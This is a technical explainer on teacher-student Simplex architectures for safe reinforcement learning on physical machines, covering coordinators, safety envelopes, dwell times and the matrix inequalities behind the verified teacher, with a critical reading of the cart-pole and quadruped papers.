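# Teacher-student architectures for safe learning on physical systems: a verified teacher correcting an unverified student

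## Learning on a real machine, and the idea of a verified backup

A teacher-student architecture for safe learning is a control design that uses two controllers to let a machine keep learning while it operates. The student learns by trial and error, and nobody has proved that its behaviour is safe. The teacher is a much simpler controller, which engineers derive from a physical model of the machine, and it has a proof of safety that holds under stated conditions. A coordinator monitors the machine and gives control to the teacher when the student brings the machine close to a safety limit. The record of each takeover goes into the student's training data. If the scheme works, takeovers become rarer as training goes on.

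Most of the work on this exact combination comes from one group of researchers at Wayne State University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Technical University of Munich. They have tested it mainly on four-legged robots and on the cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole by driving back and forth. The verified backup is a much older idea that came from industrial and defence computing in the 1990s and at first had nothing to do with machine learning.

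### Reinforcement learning in brief

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. At any moment the plant has a state, a list of measured quantities. For the cart-pole these are the angle of the pole, the position of the cart, and the velocities of both. The controller reads the state and sends an action, such as a force on the cart. The next state depends on the two together:

$$s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))$$

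A rule that picks an action for every state is a policy. A controller that an engineer designs by hand has a policy too, often just a matrix that multiplies the state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and the training signal is a reward, a number that some formula of the designer's assigns to every step: high for keeping to the commanded speed, say, and low for wasting energy. The goal, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state it, is a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

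$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

In the later systems, each student consists of two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate of the return from the next state. Here γ is the discount factor and π(s′) is the action the actor would choose in s′. The algorithm then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher Q estimates.

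The algorithm stores the recorded steps in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, give practical reasons for keeping a buffer. Data from a physical machine are expensive, so the algorithm should use each step more than once. Replaying old steps also helps keep the network from forgetting what it has learned, and drawing them at random breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps.

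Reusing old steps requires an off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) lists several suitable algorithms, including deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and soft actor-critic. They can reuse old steps because the critic's update does not depend on where the action a came from. The teacher-student scheme relies on this, which lets the critic learn from actions produced by an earlier version of the actor or by a different controller.

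### Why a simulator is not enough, and why the plant is dangerous

Engineers usually train a policy in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, and then copy it to the robot. But a simulator only approximates the real system, and a policy that has adapted to the approximation often performs worse on the hardware. This problem is called the sim-to-real gap. Engineers narrow it by making the simulator more realistic or more varied. Domain randomisation varies physical parameters such as friction from run to run, so that the policy cannot depend on one exact value, and delay randomisation does the same with lags in sensing and communication. Cao and colleagues grant that such methods help to different degrees, but argue that some part of the gap always stays hidden, which is enough to undermine a safety guarantee.

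Mao and colleagues add a second problem, which they call unknown unknowns. These are disturbances that arrive at unpredictable times and for which nobody has a model or any data. Their example is freezing rain. Newton's laws, by contrast, are known, and sensor noise with a bell-shaped distribution but an unidentified mean and variance is a known unknown, because an engineer can write down its form. Randomising a simulator does little to prepare a system for unknown unknowns, because it covers only the range of conditions that the simulator's designers thought of.

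This seems right as an argument about guarantees, but weaker as a claim that policies trained in simulators fail in practice, since many legged robots walk well using them. *Runtime Learning Machine* (2025), by Cai, Mao and colleagues, cites as motivation 351 car crashes in the United States related to driver assistance systems between July 2023 and March 2024. That figure does not settle the matter either, because it does not separate out crashes caused by a learned controller, let alone by one that was still learning.

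Training on the physical machine removes the gap between simulation and reality, because the data come from the real machine in its real surroundings. But reinforcement learning has to make mistakes. Phan and colleagues point out that a mistake by a game-playing program can at worst lose the game, while a mistake by a controller can damage the machine and injure people. A large penalty for falling does not solve this by itself, since the algorithm ordinarily has to fall before it receives the penalty. Training can also take many steps. Phan and colleagues trained networks for one million time steps to balance a simulated pendulum. At fifty steps a second, that would take more than five hours of continuous running on a physical pendulum, much of it under a policy that does not yet work.

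Engineers cannot rely on verifying the network before they switch it on, because further training changes the weights and what they proved earlier may no longer hold. Cao and colleagues therefore assume the learning controller may be faulty at any time, and look for an architecture that tolerates the fault.

### Simplex: a complicated controller with a simple one behind it

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard form of the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller, designed for performance such as manoeuvrability or fuel economy, runs the plant under normal conditions. A baseline controller, certified in advance, can keep the plant within a region of safe operation. A decision module, also certified in advance, continually checks the plant's state and switches to the baseline controller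 if the plant is about to leave that region. This keeps the plant under proper control even when the advanced controller has bugs.

The baseline controller can guarantee safety only if it takes over early enough. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan and colleagues use a ground rover whose baseline controller only brakes, as hard as it can. Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), where a is the maximum deceleration. If a is 2 m/s², the rover needs one metre to stop from 2 m/s and four metres to stop from 4 m/s. Braking can prevent a collision only if it starts while the nearest obstacle is further away than the stopping distance. The states from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant safe form its recoverable region, and there is no guarantee if the switch comes after the plant has left this region.

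The safety argument for Simplex holds regardless of what is inside the advanced controller, which makes the architecture attractive for neural networks. It requires a backup that works from everywhere in its recoverable region and a switch that always happens in time. Both depend on knowing how the plant behaves, which can change, for example when a rover drives onto ice.

Simplex began as a way to upgrade software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, report that its first applications were feedback control and radar systems, and they use examples from factories to show why it was needed. In one example, a research department found a change that clearly improved a plant's yield and quality, but the plant never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to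 modify that code had brought the whole process down.

Ordinary redundancy, which runs copies of the same program on several computers and takes the majority output, did not help with this problem. Sha and colleagues describe the resulting "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. They proposed dropping the requirement that outputs be identical. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same requirements, which they call analytic redundancy. The new controller can then run the plant as long as the plant stays within bounds, with a trusted controller ready to take over. To demonstrate this, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while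 it ran, even if they introduced bugs. They report that control could get better but not worse, though they don't say how many trials they ran.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, the first author of the 1995 report, summed up the principle in the title of his 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarises the paper's approach as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. The "HA" and "HP" in the names of the later systems come from these terms, and Sha is a co-author of all of those systems except Neural Simplex.

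The idea is still used outside this line of work. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) add a Simplex switch to neural controllers for a pendulum on a rotating arm and for a rover. They list being able to train a network directly on the physical system as one benefit. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

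### From backup to teacher

In traditional Simplex, a takeover does nothing to improve the controller that caused it. According to Phan and colleagues, the baseline controller then stays in charge forever. This is reasonable for a faulty software upgrade, which an engineer can remove and repair, but it would end a learning controller's training at the first mistake. To learn on the plant, the student must get control back after each takeover, preferably after it has improved.

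Neural Simplex (first released in 2019, though later papers cite it as 2020) returns control to its network after a takeover. It also retrains the network during takeovers, but never on the backup's own actions. The SeC-Learning Machine (SeC stands for "safe continual"), introduced by Cao and colleagues in 2024, does learn from the actions of its backup, the teacher. The teacher keeps the plant safe and corrects the student's learning. While the teacher is in control, its safe actions replace the student's unsafe ones in the replay buffer, so each takeover adds a short run of real data on how to get from the edge of the safe region back to the middle.

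Two claims follow from this design, and they need different kinds of evidence. The first is that the system stays safe at every stage of training, which Cao and colleagues call lifetime safety and say holds whether or not the student ever learns anything. This safety depends on the teacher and the coordinator, and a proof can in principle establish it. The second is that the teacher needs to take over less often as training proceeds. *Runtime Learning Machine* describes two stages, in which the student first learns from the teacher to stay within the limits and then, as takeovers become rare, improves its performance by itself. This claim needs empirical evidence because the architecture does not guarantee it. A student that never learned could keep running into the limits indefinitely, with the teacher taking over each time. Mao and colleagues report that in their cart-pole experiment the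 teacher was rarely active after episode 50.

The 2025 systems keep the same three parts. *Runtime Learning Machine* puts more emphasis on a teacher that recomputes its control law from live sensor data. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), also by Cai, Mao and colleagues, applies the scheme to a four-legged robot on uneven ground and uses the same names for student and teacher. *Real-DRL: Teach and Learn at Runtime* (NeurIPS) changes those names and lets the student start with no training, whereas the student in the SeC-Learning Machine has already been trained in a simulator or another setting.

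| System | Year | Student | Teacher | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex | 2020 | Neural Controller | Baseline Controller | Decision Module |
| SeC-Learning Machine | 2024 | HP-Student | HA-Teacher | Coordinator |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 2025 | HP-Student | HA-Teacher | Coordinator |
| Real-DRL | 2025 | DRL-Student | PHY-Teacher | Trigger |

The first row fits loosely, since the baseline controller in Neural Simplex supplies no training data and so teaches only in a weak sense. Still, the later papers describe Neural Simplex somewhat unfairly. *Runtime Learning Machine* groups it with architectures that treat the learning controller as a black box and in which that controller cannot learn from the backup. The point about learning from the backup is accurate, but the black-box description is not. Phan and colleagues present their neural controller as a departure from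 the black box of traditional Simplex because their system can retrain it.

In machine learning, "teacher-student" more commonly refers to distillation, in which a network (usually a smaller one) trains to reproduce another network's outputs as closely as possible. The teacher in Real-DRL is instead a matrix, computed from a physical model, that multiplies the plant's distance from a target state. It acts only near the safety limits and does nothing for the task beyond keeping the plant safe. The student also receives the teacher's actions as recorded steps with rewards, so the critic evaluates them like any others, and the training doesn't require the actor to match them. Phan and colleagues considered plain imitation of the backup for Neural Simplex, but preferred reinforcement learning because a network that imitates a cautious controller may lose the performance that justified using a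 network.

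## The coordinator: when control changes hands

The coordinator is the simplest of the three parts. It contains no neural network and does not learn. Its only task is to give the teacher control in time, which it does by comparing the plant's state with fixed limits at every sampling step.

The SeC-Learning Machine's coordinator condenses the state into one number and gives the teacher control for a fixed number of steps. Real-DRL's coordinator instead checks each limit separately and gives control back to the student as soon as the plant is within bounds again.

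### The safety set and the buffer inside it

The designers begin by writing down the safety set, the states that the plant must never leave. Mao and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{S} = \{\, s : -c < C s < c \,\}$$

where s is the state, each row of the matrix C picks out one quantity to limit, and the vector c holds the limits. The version that Cao and colleagues use also allows the upper and lower limits to differ. A second set of the same form restricts the actions, for example to the force that a motor can produce.

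The cart-pole in Real-DRL is simulated and stands in for a physical machine. The cart weighs 0.94 kg and the pole 0.23 kg. The cart must stay within 1 m of the centre of its track and the pole within 1 radian (57°) of upright. The safety set does not limit either velocity. The controller can push with up to 50 newtons, and the coordinator reads the state 50 times a second.

Inside the safety set lies the self-learning space, which is the same set shrunk by a factor η:

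$$\mathbb{L} = \{\, s : -\eta c < C s < \eta c \,\}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1$$

The student acts freely in this space, which extends to 0.7 m and 0.7 rad with the cart-pole's η of 0.7. The rest of the safety set is the buffer zone, which is 0.3 m or 0.3 rad wide on each side. The buffer is needed because the teacher cannot correct the plant's motion instantly. Mao and colleagues attribute the delay to computation, communication, the interval between sensor readings, and the motors' response time.

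### The safety envelope: one number for many limits

A plant may have many limits, while a reward is a single number. This was the original reason for the safety envelope, an ellipsoid that fits inside the safety set:

$$\Omega = \{\, s : s^\top P s \le 1 \,\}$$

P is a symmetric matrix, and sᵀPs is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the state's entries. It is 0 at the target state, grows as the plant moves away from it, and equals 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid. For symmetric limits, the ellipsoid fits inside the safety set if every row Cᵢ of C, with its limit cᵢ, satisfies

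$$C_i P^{-1} C_i^\top \le c_i^2$$

because the square root of the left-hand side is the furthest that the ellipsoid extends in that direction. Cao and colleagues count the plant as safe only while it stays inside the ellipsoid, which is stricter than staying inside the safety set.

They choose P using a simplified model of the plant as well as the limits. Their conditions require sᵀPs to shrink from step to step under a simple linear control law, and this brings the velocities into the calculation. Take the matrix they publish for their own cart-pole, which has slightly different limits (0.9 m and 0.8 rad). With the cart at rest in the centre, the pole at angle θ and turning at ω radians per second, the formula reduces to

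$$s^\top P s \approx 28.3\,\theta^2 + 11.6\,\theta\omega + 1.27\,\omega^2$$

A pole that leans by 0.1 rad and is not moving scores 0.28. If it is falling further at 0.3 rad/s, it scores 0.75, and if it is swinging back up at the same speed, it scores only 0.05. The angle is the same in all three cases, so a check on the angle alone could not distinguish them.

Position and angle interact too. The cart has to drive right to save a pole that leans right, which is a problem if the cart is already near the right-hand end of the track. In the same matrix, a stationary cart 0.1 m to the right scores 0.76 if its pole leans 0.1 rad to the right, and 0.08 if it leans that far to the left.

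The ellipsoid leaves out much of the safety set. When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is motionless, the ellipsoid's boundary is at a pole angle of 0.19 rad, less than a quarter of the permitted 0.8 rad. The ellipsoid includes larger angles at some other combinations of position and velocity.

Real-DRL also has an ellipsoid, but uses it only to decide how much of each training batch comes from the teacher's data. Mao and colleagues choose the largest-volume ellipsoid that fits inside the safety set. For their cart-pole, as they state the problem, there is no largest ellipsoid, because the safety set has no velocity limits and the ellipsoid can be stretched indefinitely in those directions. They list velocity ranges for the simulator, and the problem has a solution if these count as limits.

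### SeC-Learning: a threshold and a fixed dwell time

In the SeC-Learning Machine, the teacher takes over at the first time t when the ellipsoid value reaches a threshold ε below 1:

$$s(t)^\top P\, s(t) \ge \varepsilon$$

The teacher then keeps control for τ steps, called the dwell time, before the student resumes. Cao and colleagues set ε to 0.6 for the cart-pole. Because the value is quadratic, this shrinks the ellipsoid to √0.6, or about 77%, of its size in every direction. For their quadruped, they give 0.65 in the main text and 0.6 in the appendix.

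A dwell time lets the teacher bring the plant well into the interior, so the student has room to make mistakes when it resumes. It also produces a run of safe actions for the student's training data.

The length of the dwell time follows from how fast the teacher works. At takeover, the teacher picks a target state nearer the centre. Let e be the plant's distance from that target, as a vector, and let V = eᵀP̂e measure its size, where P̂ is a matrix that the teacher computes along with its control law. If the teacher's proof holds, V shrinks by at least a factor β, between 0 and 1, at every step:

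$$V(k+1) \le \beta\, V(k)$$

After τ steps, V is at most β^τ times its starting value V₀. Suppose the designers want V to be no larger than some small δ before the student resumes. They need β^τ V₀ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives τ ln β ≤ ln δ − ln V₀, and dividing by ln β, which is negative, reverses the inequality:

$$\tau \ge \left\lceil \frac{\ln \delta - \ln V_0}{\ln \beta} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of steps. As an example with invented numbers, take β = 0.9, V₀ = 1 and δ = 0.35. The fraction is −1.050 / −0.105, or about 9.96, so the teacher needs 10 steps. (After nine steps the bound is still 0.387, and after ten it is 0.349.)

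Cao and colleagues use τ = 10 in both of their experiments, which is a third of a second on their cart-pole, but do not report the δ behind it. It is hard to check whether ten steps are enough. They list a parameter α for the teacher's inequalities, equal to 0.95 for the cart-pole and 0.99 for the quadruped, but those inequalities contain β and no α. If α is a misprint for β, ten steps guarantee that V falls to at most 60% of its starting value on the cart-pole and at most 90% on the quadruped. These are worst-case bounds, and the real teacher may well do better, but 90% is much larger than the "very small" δ they describe.

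The rule also returns control when the dwell time ends, regardless of the plant's state. If the plant is still over the threshold, the same condition triggers another takeover.

### Real-DRL: control returns when the plant is back inside

In Mao and colleagues' Real-DRL, the teacher takes over when the previous state was inside the self-learning space and the current one is on its boundary. The teacher has no preset dwell time and stays in control until the plant's state is back inside.

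A plant sampled every 20 milliseconds will almost never land exactly on a boundary. Algorithm 1, the pseudocode for the full system, instead tests whether the new state is outside the self-learning space. The following example uses invented positions to show one pass through the algorithm on the cart-pole.

1. The cart is at 0.68 m and moving outwards. The student's network reads the state and outputs a force, which the motor applies for one step.
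2. The next reading is 0.72 m. This is outside the self-learning space, so the coordinator gives control to the teacher.
3. The teacher updates its model of the plant from this reading, sets a target nearer the centre, and solves a set of matrix inequalities to get a control law.
4. The teacher's force acts on the cart for one step, and the next reading is 0.75 m.
5. The algorithm computes a reward for the teacher's step and stores the step in a replay buffer reserved for the teacher's experience. It then draws a batch from this buffer and the student's own, and updates the student's networks.
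6. Since 0.75 m is still outside, the teacher acts again with the same control law. Once a reading falls below 0.7 m, with the pole within 0.7 rad too, the student resumes.

If the reading in step 2 had been inside, the algorithm would have stored the student's step in the student's buffer, updated the networks, and let the student act again. Training therefore continues whichever controller is active.

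The pseudocode stores a student's step only if the step ends inside the self-learning space, so the step that carried the cart from 0.68 to 0.72 m and caused the takeover goes into neither buffer. This may be a slip, because elsewhere Mao and colleagues describe storing the experience from the student's whole period in control. If their code does follow the pseudocode, the student never trains on the actions that took it out of the self-learning space, though it does train on what the teacher did afterwards.

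### How long the buffer lasts

The listed top speeds for the cart-pole are 3 m/s for the cart and 4.5 rad/s for the pole. In one 20 ms step, the cart can move 0.06 m and the pole can turn 0.09 rad. At these speeds, a buffer of 0.3 lasts five steps (100 ms) for the cart and a little over three (67 ms) for the pole. The coordinator may also detect the crossing up to one step late, since the plant can pass the boundary just after a reading.

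Computation may take up part of this time. Mao and colleagues report that solving the teacher's inequalities takes between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds with standard tools, and call the effect negligible. At 50 readings a second, 0.04 seconds is two steps, more than half the time available when the pole is moving at top speed.

By a rough calculation, the cart needs nearly all of its 0.30 m buffer to stop. The full force of 50 N on a total mass of 1.17 kg gives a deceleration of about 43 m/s², so stopping from 3 m/s takes v²/(2a), or 0.11 m. Late detection adds 0.06 m and a solver that needs 40 ms adds 0.12 m, for a total of about 0.29 m. This is optimistic because it ignores the pole, which may need a push in the opposite direction.

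Raising η to 0.8 would give the student more room and probably cause fewer takeovers, but it would leave a buffer of only 0.2 m, too narrow for a cart at top speed with that solver delay. Lowering it to 0.5 would give the teacher plenty of time, but the self-learning space would cover only a quarter of the permitted combinations of position and angle, compared with 49% at η = 0.7. The student would learn little about the rest through its own trial and error. The conditions of the safety proof restrict η, but Mao and colleagues give no formula relating it to the plant's speed or to the delays the buffer is meant to allow for.

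Running both controllers in parallel recovers some of this room. In the SeC-Learning Machine, the teacher computes even while the student is in control. A separate process keeps solving the inequalities for the latest state, so a control law is ready when the coordinator needs one. Cao and colleagues warn that the plant could otherwise get out of control during the delay. In the calculation above, removing the 0.12 m of travel during the solve cuts the necessary buffer to about 0.17 m, which would allow an η of up to 0.83. Each solve takes time, so the law ready at takeover is based on a slightly older state, but Cao and colleagues state that their inequalities account for this delay.

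Mao and colleagues also intend the two controllers to run in parallel, with the student on a graphics processor and the teacher on the main processor. But their pseudocode runs the solver after the takeover, so the solver's speed matters. They wrote a faster solver in C and timed it on the larger inequalities of a simulated quadruped. It took 14 ms on a desktop computer, 36 ms on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin (a small computer for robots) and 150 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4. The quadruped's controller runs 30 steps a second, or one every 33 ms, so the desktop finishes within a step, the Jetson takes slightly longer than one, and the Raspberry Pi takes four and a half. Mao and colleagues conclude that the solver suits devices with little computing power. For the Raspberry Pi, that seems plausible only if a control law is ready before the takeover.

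### Rapid back-and-forth switching

A rule that returns control to the student at the same boundary where it took control away can switch very often. If the student pushes the cart out past 0.7 m and the teacher brings it back to 0.69 m, the student, whose network has barely changed, may push it straight out again. The teacher aims for a point well inside the self-learning space, but Real-DRL returns control to the student long before the cart gets there. Engineers often avoid this problem by using two thresholds, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The dwell time in the SeC-Learning Machine has a similar effect.

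The problem is milder than it looks when the limit is on position. A cart can re-enter the self-learning space only while moving inwards, so the student takes over when the cart is already moving away from the limit. This does not help when the limit is on velocity, as with the quadrupeds' forward speed. Mao and colleagues use the activation ratio, the share of an episode during which the teacher is in control, to measure how often the teacher is needed. This ratio is the same for one takeover of a hundred steps as for fifty takeovers of two steps each, so it does not show how common the problem is.

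The dwell time reduces the student's practice because the teacher keeps control for the full ten steps even if the plant is safe after three.

### Predicting the danger, and other monitors

The coordinator in Real-DRL considers where the plant is but not where it is going. A cart at 0.65 m moving outwards at 3 m/s stays under the student's control, while one at 0.72 m drifting outwards at 1 cm/s triggers a takeover, although it would take 28 seconds to reach the limit. Reachability analysis would handle both cases better. It computes all the states the plant could reach within the next few steps, and the coordinator would act if any of them came too close to the limits. Mao and colleagues suggest it for future work, as a way to give early warning. Nesti and colleagues point out that the computation can be too heavy for a real-time system with little memory and processing power, and that it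 scales badly with the number of state variables.

For their own pendulum, Nesti and colleagues use the region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup controller is certain to bring the pendulum back to balance. Engineers can estimate this region by finding a function of the state that keeps decreasing under the backup controller. Such estimates always lie inside the true region, so they err on the side of safety. The region of attraction is closer to the original Simplex idea than the self-learning space is, because its boundary depends on what the backup can do. In Real-DRL the boundary is a scaled copy of the limits, which does not by itself establish that the teacher can recover from every point on it. The region-of-attraction method does not carry over directly to Real-DRL, because it assumes a fixed backup controller and Real-DRL's teacher computes a new control law at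 every takeover.

Nesti and colleagues find it hard to write equations that cover every dangerous situation for a rover among obstacles. They use "safety envelope" to mean a list of limits on speed, position and distance to obstacles, which is much like the safety set here and different from what this report calls a safety envelope. They run the monitor and the backup controller in one virtual machine and the neural network in another, so a crash or a cyber-attack on the network's side should not stop the switch from working. Cao and colleagues ran their controllers as parallel processes on one desktop computer and do not describe any such separation.

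All of these monitors check the plant's state, so they respond only after a bad action has had its effect. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), designed for obstacle detection in self-driving vehicles, checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. If the learned software proposes an action that violates a safety constraint, the safety layer sends back the constraint and requests a new proposal. The safety layer imposes its own action only if the second proposal also fails. An earlier version could intervene only by bringing the vehicle to a full stop, and the second proposal is meant to avoid unnecessary stops.

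Checking actions in advance would remove the need for a buffer that absorbs the student's last mistake, but it requires a check that reliably predicts what each action will do. Bansal and colleagues assume they have such a check. They also assume that the vehicle starts in a set of states where a safe action is always available, and that this action keeps it in the set. From these assumptions, they prove that the system always picks an action that satisfies the constraints. The proof covers one step at a time, so an action from the learned software could satisfy every constraint now and still lead to a state with no safe action, unless the engineers have written the constraints to exclude that.

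## The teacher: a controller recomputed at each takeover

After a takeover, the teacher must return the plant to safety within the room left in the buffer zone. The teacher's control law multiplies the plant's deviation from a target state by a matrix called the gain. In a traditional Simplex design, engineers compute the backup controller's gain once, before the plant runs, whereas the teacher in Real-DRL computes a new gain at every takeover from the plant's current state.

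### Three duties

Mao and colleagues call a teacher safe if it meets three requirements during each takeover:

- The plant's state stays in the safety set.
- The teacher's own actions stay within their limits.
- The state is back in the self-learning space when the takeover ends.

The limit on actions is needed because a proof that assumes a push of 200 newtons doesn't apply to a cart-pole whose motor can produce only 50. The last requirement protects the student's learning. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* points out that a teacher that kept the robot safe in the buffer zone but never brought it back would stay in control, and the student would get no practice of its own.

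### A model of the plant, frozen at takeover

The teacher's model comes from known physics. Real-DRL uses θ both for the pole's angle and for the size of the patch, so in what follows θ is the patch size and ψ is the pole's angle. Let ω be the pole's angular velocity, a the force on the cart, M the total mass (1.17 kg), m the mass of the pole (0.23 kg), l half the pole's length (0.32 m) and g the acceleration due to gravity. The pole's angular acceleration is then

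$$\dot\omega = \frac{M g \sin\psi \;-\; m l\,\omega^2 \sin\psi\cos\psi \;-\; a\cos\psi}{l\left(\tfrac{4}{3}M - m\cos^2\psi\right)}$$

A similar equation gives the acceleration of the cart. Neither equation includes friction.

The standard tools for computing a gain need a linear model, in which the next state is one matrix times the state plus another matrix times the action. The equation above is not linear, because it contains sines, cosines and a square. But it can take a linear form if the matrices themselves may depend on the state. For example, g sin ψ equals (g sin ψ / ψ) times ψ, so the bracket can go into the matrix and the remaining ψ is an entry of the state. Doing this for every term gives matrices Â(s) and B̂(s), and this step involves no approximation. One sampling step of 1/50 of a second then gives

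$$s(t+1) \approx A(s)\,s(t) + B(s)\,a(t), \qquad A(s) = I + \tfrac{1}{50}\hat A(s), \quad B(s) = \tfrac{1}{50}\hat B(s)$$

where I is the identity matrix. At takeover, the teacher inserts the measured state s(k) into these formulas and keeps the resulting numbers until the takeover ends.

The numbers change noticeably with the angle. Using the published masses and lengths, and leaving out a small term in ω, the row for the pole's angular velocity is

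$$\omega(t+1) = \omega(t) + 0.539\,\psi(t) - 0.0470\,a(t) \quad \text{(upright)}$$
$$\omega(t+1) = \omega(t) + 0.463\,\psi(t) - 0.0335\,a(t) \quad \text{(at 0.7 rad)}$$

A push on the cart has about 29% less effect on the pole when it leans at 0.7 rad than when it is upright. At that angle, a controller using the upright model would calculate that 8.0 newtons is just enough to stop the pole's fall from speeding up, but the force required is 9.7 newtons. A teacher that always used the upright model would push too weakly when the plant is closest to its limits.

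### The target and the patch

The teacher does not aim for the centre of the safety set. Its target is a scaled-down copy of the state at takeover:

$$s^* = \chi\, s(k), \qquad 0 < \chi < 1$$

For the cart-pole χ is 0.3, so a takeover at 0.7 rad gives a target of 0.21 rad. The target also includes 30% of the velocities at takeover. As in the dwell-time rule, e(t) = s(t) − s\* is the plant's distance from the target, or error. The teacher's action is

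$$a(t) = F\,e(t)$$

where F is the gain. The error changes from step to step according to

$$e(t+1) = A\,e(t) + B\,a(t) + h(e(t))$$

with A and B frozen at s(k). The last term, h, is the model mismatch, the part of the plant's motion that A and B do not predict. It contains friction, disturbances, and the drift of the true coefficients as the pole moves away from the angle at takeover.

Some mismatch also remains at the target even if the teacher's physics is perfect, because a leaning pole is not in balance. Suppose the pole is at rest exactly at the target, leaning by 0.21 rad. The error is zero, so the teacher applies no force, and without h the model predicts that the pole will stay where it is. But gravity adds about 0.1 rad/s to its speed in the next step.

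The patch is the region around the target in which the teacher's proof is meant to hold:

$$\mathbb{P}_k = \{\, s : -\theta c < C\,(s - s^*) < \theta c \,\}, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1$$

The patch is the safety set scaled by θ and centred on the target. For the cart-pole, where θ is 0.5, a takeover at 0.7 rad produces a patch from −0.29 to 0.71 rad. It ends only 0.01 rad beyond the angle at takeover, although the safety limit is at 1 rad.

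The patch has to be large enough to contain the starting state, which is a fraction (1 − χ)η of the limit away from the target. (As before, η is the relative size of the self-learning space.) It also has to be small enough to fit inside the safety set. Mao and colleagues combine these demands in one condition:

$$\eta < \theta + \chi\eta < 1$$

For the cart-pole, with η = 0.7 and χ = 0.3, θ must lie between 0.49 and 0.79. Aiming for the centre (χ = 0) would need a patch with θ above 0.7, and the frozen model would have to be accurate over a larger region.

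### What the matrix inequalities enforce

The teacher still needs a gain F and a matrix P. The matrix defines V = eᵀPe, the measure of the error's size that the dwell-time rule uses. The states with V < 1 form an ellipsoid around the target. The proof shows that the teacher keeps the plant inside this ellipsoid and shrinks V until the plant is back in the self-learning space.

The conditions on F and P contain products of the two, which convex solvers cannot handle. Mao and colleagues therefore use a standard substitution, Q = P⁻¹ and R = FQ, which turns the conditions into linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), meaning that they are linear in the unknowns. The notation M ≻ 0 means that xᵀMx is positive for every non-zero vector x, the matrix counterpart of a positive number.

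**The ellipsoid lies inside the patch.** Let C̄ be the matrix C with each row divided by its patch limit. The inequality is

$$I - \bar C\, Q\, \bar C^\top \succ 0$$

For the cart-pole, this keeps the ellipsoid within 0.5 m and 0.5 rad of the target.

**The action stays within its limits.** This takes two inequalities and an auxiliary matrix T:

$$I - \bar D\, T\, \bar D^\top \succ 0, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} Q & R^\top \\ R & T \end{bmatrix} \succ 0$$

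Here D̄ contains the limits on the actions. The cart-pole has one action, so T is a single number. The left-hand inequality then means that T is less than 50², and the right-hand one means that FQFᵀ is less than T. The largest force F·e anywhere in the ellipsoid is the square root of FQFᵀ, so the force stays below 50 newtons while the plant is inside the ellipsoid.

**The starting state lies inside the ellipsoid.** With n the number of entries in the state, and diag(s(k)) the matrix that has the state at takeover on its diagonal, the condition is

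$$Q - n\,\mathrm{diag}(s(k))^2 \succ 0$$

It implies that s(k)ᵀP s(k) < 1. The starting error is (1 − χ)s(k), which is smaller, so V also starts below 1.

**The error shrinks.** The largest inequality is

$$\begin{bmatrix} \alpha Q & (AQ + BR)^\top \\ AQ + BR & Q/(1+\phi) \end{bmatrix} \succ 0$$

where α is between 0 and 1 and φ is a positive number. It is equivalent to

$$(1+\phi)\,(A+BF)^\top P\,(A+BF) \prec \alpha P$$

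When the teacher is in control and there is no mismatch, the matrix A + BF maps the error at one step to the error at the next. By the inequality, V would then fall at every step to less than α/(1+φ) of its previous value. With the cart-pole's α = 0.9 and φ = 0.01, that factor is about 0.89. The margin φ leaves room for the mismatch.

As printed, the condition on the starting state is too strict. For a takeover at 0.7 rad, it requires the ellipsoid to extend more than √4 × 0.7 = 1.4 rad from its centre, while the patch condition keeps it within 0.5 rad. No Q can satisfy both with the published cart-pole settings. The proof requires only that the starting error of 0.49 rad lie inside the ellipsoid, which a weaker inequality could express without this conflict. Mao and colleagues' code probably differs from the printed version. Their two program listings swap Q and T in the conditions for the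 patch and the action limits, which for the cart-pole would multiply matrices of incompatible sizes, and the Python listing omits the inequality connecting T to the gain.

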